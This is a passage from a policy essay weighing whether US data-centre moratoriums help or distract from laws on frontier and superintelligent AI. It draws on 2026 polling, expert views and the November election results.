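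How pollsters ask the question explains part of the disagreement. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people how far each of five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced them. Nearly 80 per cent of both supporters and opponents said all five had. AI therefore seems to be one of several reasons for many people, but most don't think of it first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that regular users of AI are less negative about the technology than others but no less negative about data centres, which also suggests that the two opinions are partly separate.

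If most opponents mainly object to the data centers themselves, many could leave a wider campaign once a developer met their objections, as parents did after the 1963 treaty ended atmospheric nuclear tests. But cheaper electricity alone might not satisfy them. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 people in which worries about a community's quality of life, which are harder for a company to remove, counted twice as much as electricity prices in explaining views on data centers.

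The fear that one party will capture the issue fits Congress better than it fits voters. Gallup found that majorities in every party group opposed local data centres, though 56 per cent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 per cent of Republicans. Brookings notes that the Republican representative Nancy Mace has supported a moratorium in South Carolina, and in Texas a Republican governor froze permits. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes the backlash against AI as creating strange alliances, such as the one between Sanders and Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. But Sanders and the other sponsors of the federal bans are on the left, and a Republican senator may care more about who wrote a bill than about what his voters think of data centres.

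### Many aims in one bill

Purser also objects that the March bill tries to solve too many problems and is therefore less likely to solve any of them. Someone who wants federal review of AI models but dislikes the bill's union requirements has to accept both or oppose the bill.

Combining many aims can also help a bill, because each brings supporters. Congress passes some of its largest laws this way. It works when the extra provisions attract the votes a bill still lacks, but the March bill's conditions appeal mostly to people who would vote for it anyway. The bill would need Republican votes in the Senate, and few Republicans want to give local communities a veto over data centres and require union jobs there.

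Purser thinks that for a bill with so little chance of passing, "the second-order effects of a bill are the effects". She lists both good and bad effects. Republicans might think harder about AI instead of going along with the Trump administration, and Democrats might write better proposals of their own. How other offices respond depends on whether they treat the bill as a blueprint or as a warning to AI companies.

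Bundling is easy to undo, because a sponsor can reintroduce the safety provisions alone. Casar has suggested doing this for the superintelligence ban with a "skinny bill." A proposal's reputation may be harder to change, since opponents can keep attacking the original version.

### The case against half-measures

People who want a comprehensive halt sometimes worry that a partial ban will convince the public that someone has dealt with the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book arguing for a halt, declined in 2023 to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for far too little, though he considered such a pause better than none.

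In a comment on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reader recalls Yudkowsky complaining that small issues which "obviously wouldn't kill everyone" had derailed the effort to prevent extinction. Another commenter explains that someone might think so because a person who believes AI's real problem is some present harm will look for a clever way to fix it, and may draw money and talented people away from work on preventing extinction. Companies could then keep building more powerful systems as long as those systems did not show that one fault.

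Many partial bans could give false assurance. If the law forbids training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a company can describe everything smaller as legal and therefore safe, though nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model. A test for superintelligence could likewise make any model found to fall short of it seem safe. A ban on data centres seems less likely to mislead people about AI, since hardly anyone would think that a halt in construction proves existing models are safe. It could still relieve political pressure, and Brookings says moratoriums "may temporarily quiet communities' resistance".

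The concern about distraction is not a reason to reject every partial measure. People at MIRI who support a halt to AI development still recommend early steps that a halt would need, such as tracking chips. They could judge a partial ban the same way, by whether a halt would need it.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) worry mainly about the wealth and power of AI companies, and think data centres distract from that problem. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they suspect that the companies may be glad to have their opponents occupied with construction, because they can lose many projects and still win when it matters. In Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, local officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead.

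Schneier and Sanders also want less talk about superintelligence, because they think such talk makes the companies' products seem more important than they are. What counts as a distraction therefore depends on which danger a person considers most serious. Their argument gives someone worried about catastrophe no reason to abandon a ban, but it supports Masley's impression that local opposition seldom stops the projects that matter most.

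### Coalitions and first steps

A reader of Purser's essay defended the March bill as a way to build a coalition, arguing that someone worried about jobs or the environment may listen to an argument about catastrophe from a senator who takes those concerns seriously. The reader compared this with the campaign to build more housing, which has united property developers, young renters, free-market libertarians and even some socialists, many of whom dislike one another.

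Some evidence suggests that people respond better to dangers close to their own lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and say that concern rises when campaigners talk about harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This supports starting with familiar harms, but it does not establish that people who join for one reason later adopt another, as the coalition needs them to. The polls leave this uncertain, because few opponents of data centres mention AI without prompting.

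A proposed ban can also make milder laws look moderate. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), Irwin observes that business-friendly Democrats often prefer softer versions of progressive proposals, such as pacing the development of advanced AI instead of banning it. Masley fears that the same comparison will make rules for frontier models look weak. Both effects could occur, and which matters more depends on whose support a law still needs. A sponsor who needs Republican votes in the Senate should welcome a proposal that makes his own look cautious, but a Democrat in a primary election may find that it makes his own look weak.

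Sanders wants to change what politicians discuss. When he introduced the superintelligence bill, he said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). His record counts against the claim that politicians will propose a moratorium and then consider the matter closed, because six months after his data-centre bill he introduced the superintelligence bill, which is aimed at AI itself.

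Sanders's behaviour is weak evidence about other senators, because he already spoke of AI as a threat to humanity when he promoted the first bill and may have been planning to go further all along. Masley's account is more likely to fit a politician with no particular interest in AI who wants to answer angry letters about a local building. Testing it would require tracking how officials who supported moratoriums later voted on frontier models.

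### What the November elections changed

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose the more restrictive outcome in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 17 full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, along with weaker measures such as zoning rules and non-binding statements of opposition. They also rejected 13 proposals favourable to data centres, seven of which had no legal force. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

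The results probably overstate the strength of national opposition, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where a dispute has already begun. But opposition clearly extends beyond those places. In Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, an October poll found that 71 per cent of residents favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The worries Trapnell lists include water, electricity, land and noise. None of the measures Bonatesta describes would regulate an AI model, so a vote for one is little evidence of whether the voter also wants limits on superintelligence.

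Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered in the congressional elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI did not decide votes outside some local contests. People can call an issue major without changing which party they vote for, so Hashim may be right despite the exit poll.

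Hashim still considers strong legislation on frontier AI much more likely than before the election. He expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Such a bill would be tougher than the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party cannot wait until 2028 to act. The data-centre campaign was at its height during the same months, so it has not stopped a rival agenda from gaining ground. It may have helped that agenda by making politicians want to address AI, though the hacking incidents and Democratic victories could explain the gains just as well.

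The election strengthens the distraction argument in one respect. A serious frontier law now has a real chance of passing, so a ban could take votes from it. That risk was small in March 2026, when a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass such a law. Irwin and colleagues describe Democrats as divided among moratoriums, worker protection, independent audits of frontier models, and easier measures such as disclosure rules. A party insider told them, "There is no plan." Data-centre bans and superintelligence bans could both get serious consideration, and each would compete for committee time with the bill Hashim expects.

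The claim that data-centre bans achieve nothing is also harder to defend if many places adopt them. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 per cent of planned American growth in capacity. By the simplified calculation used earlier for Texas, losing all of that growth for a year would delay progress by about three and a half months. The actual delay would be shorter, because much of the construction would probably move elsewhere or only start late, but it would still be far longer than the few hours estimated for a single state.

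Democratic leaders can reduce the risk of crowding out by holding a vote on a strong frontier bill before one on a moratorium. Hashim thinks they may need only four Republican senators to pass the bill, and delaying the moratorium vote would make those four easier to find. The climate experiments also support this order, since people who considered the carbon tax first were no less willing to support the nudge.
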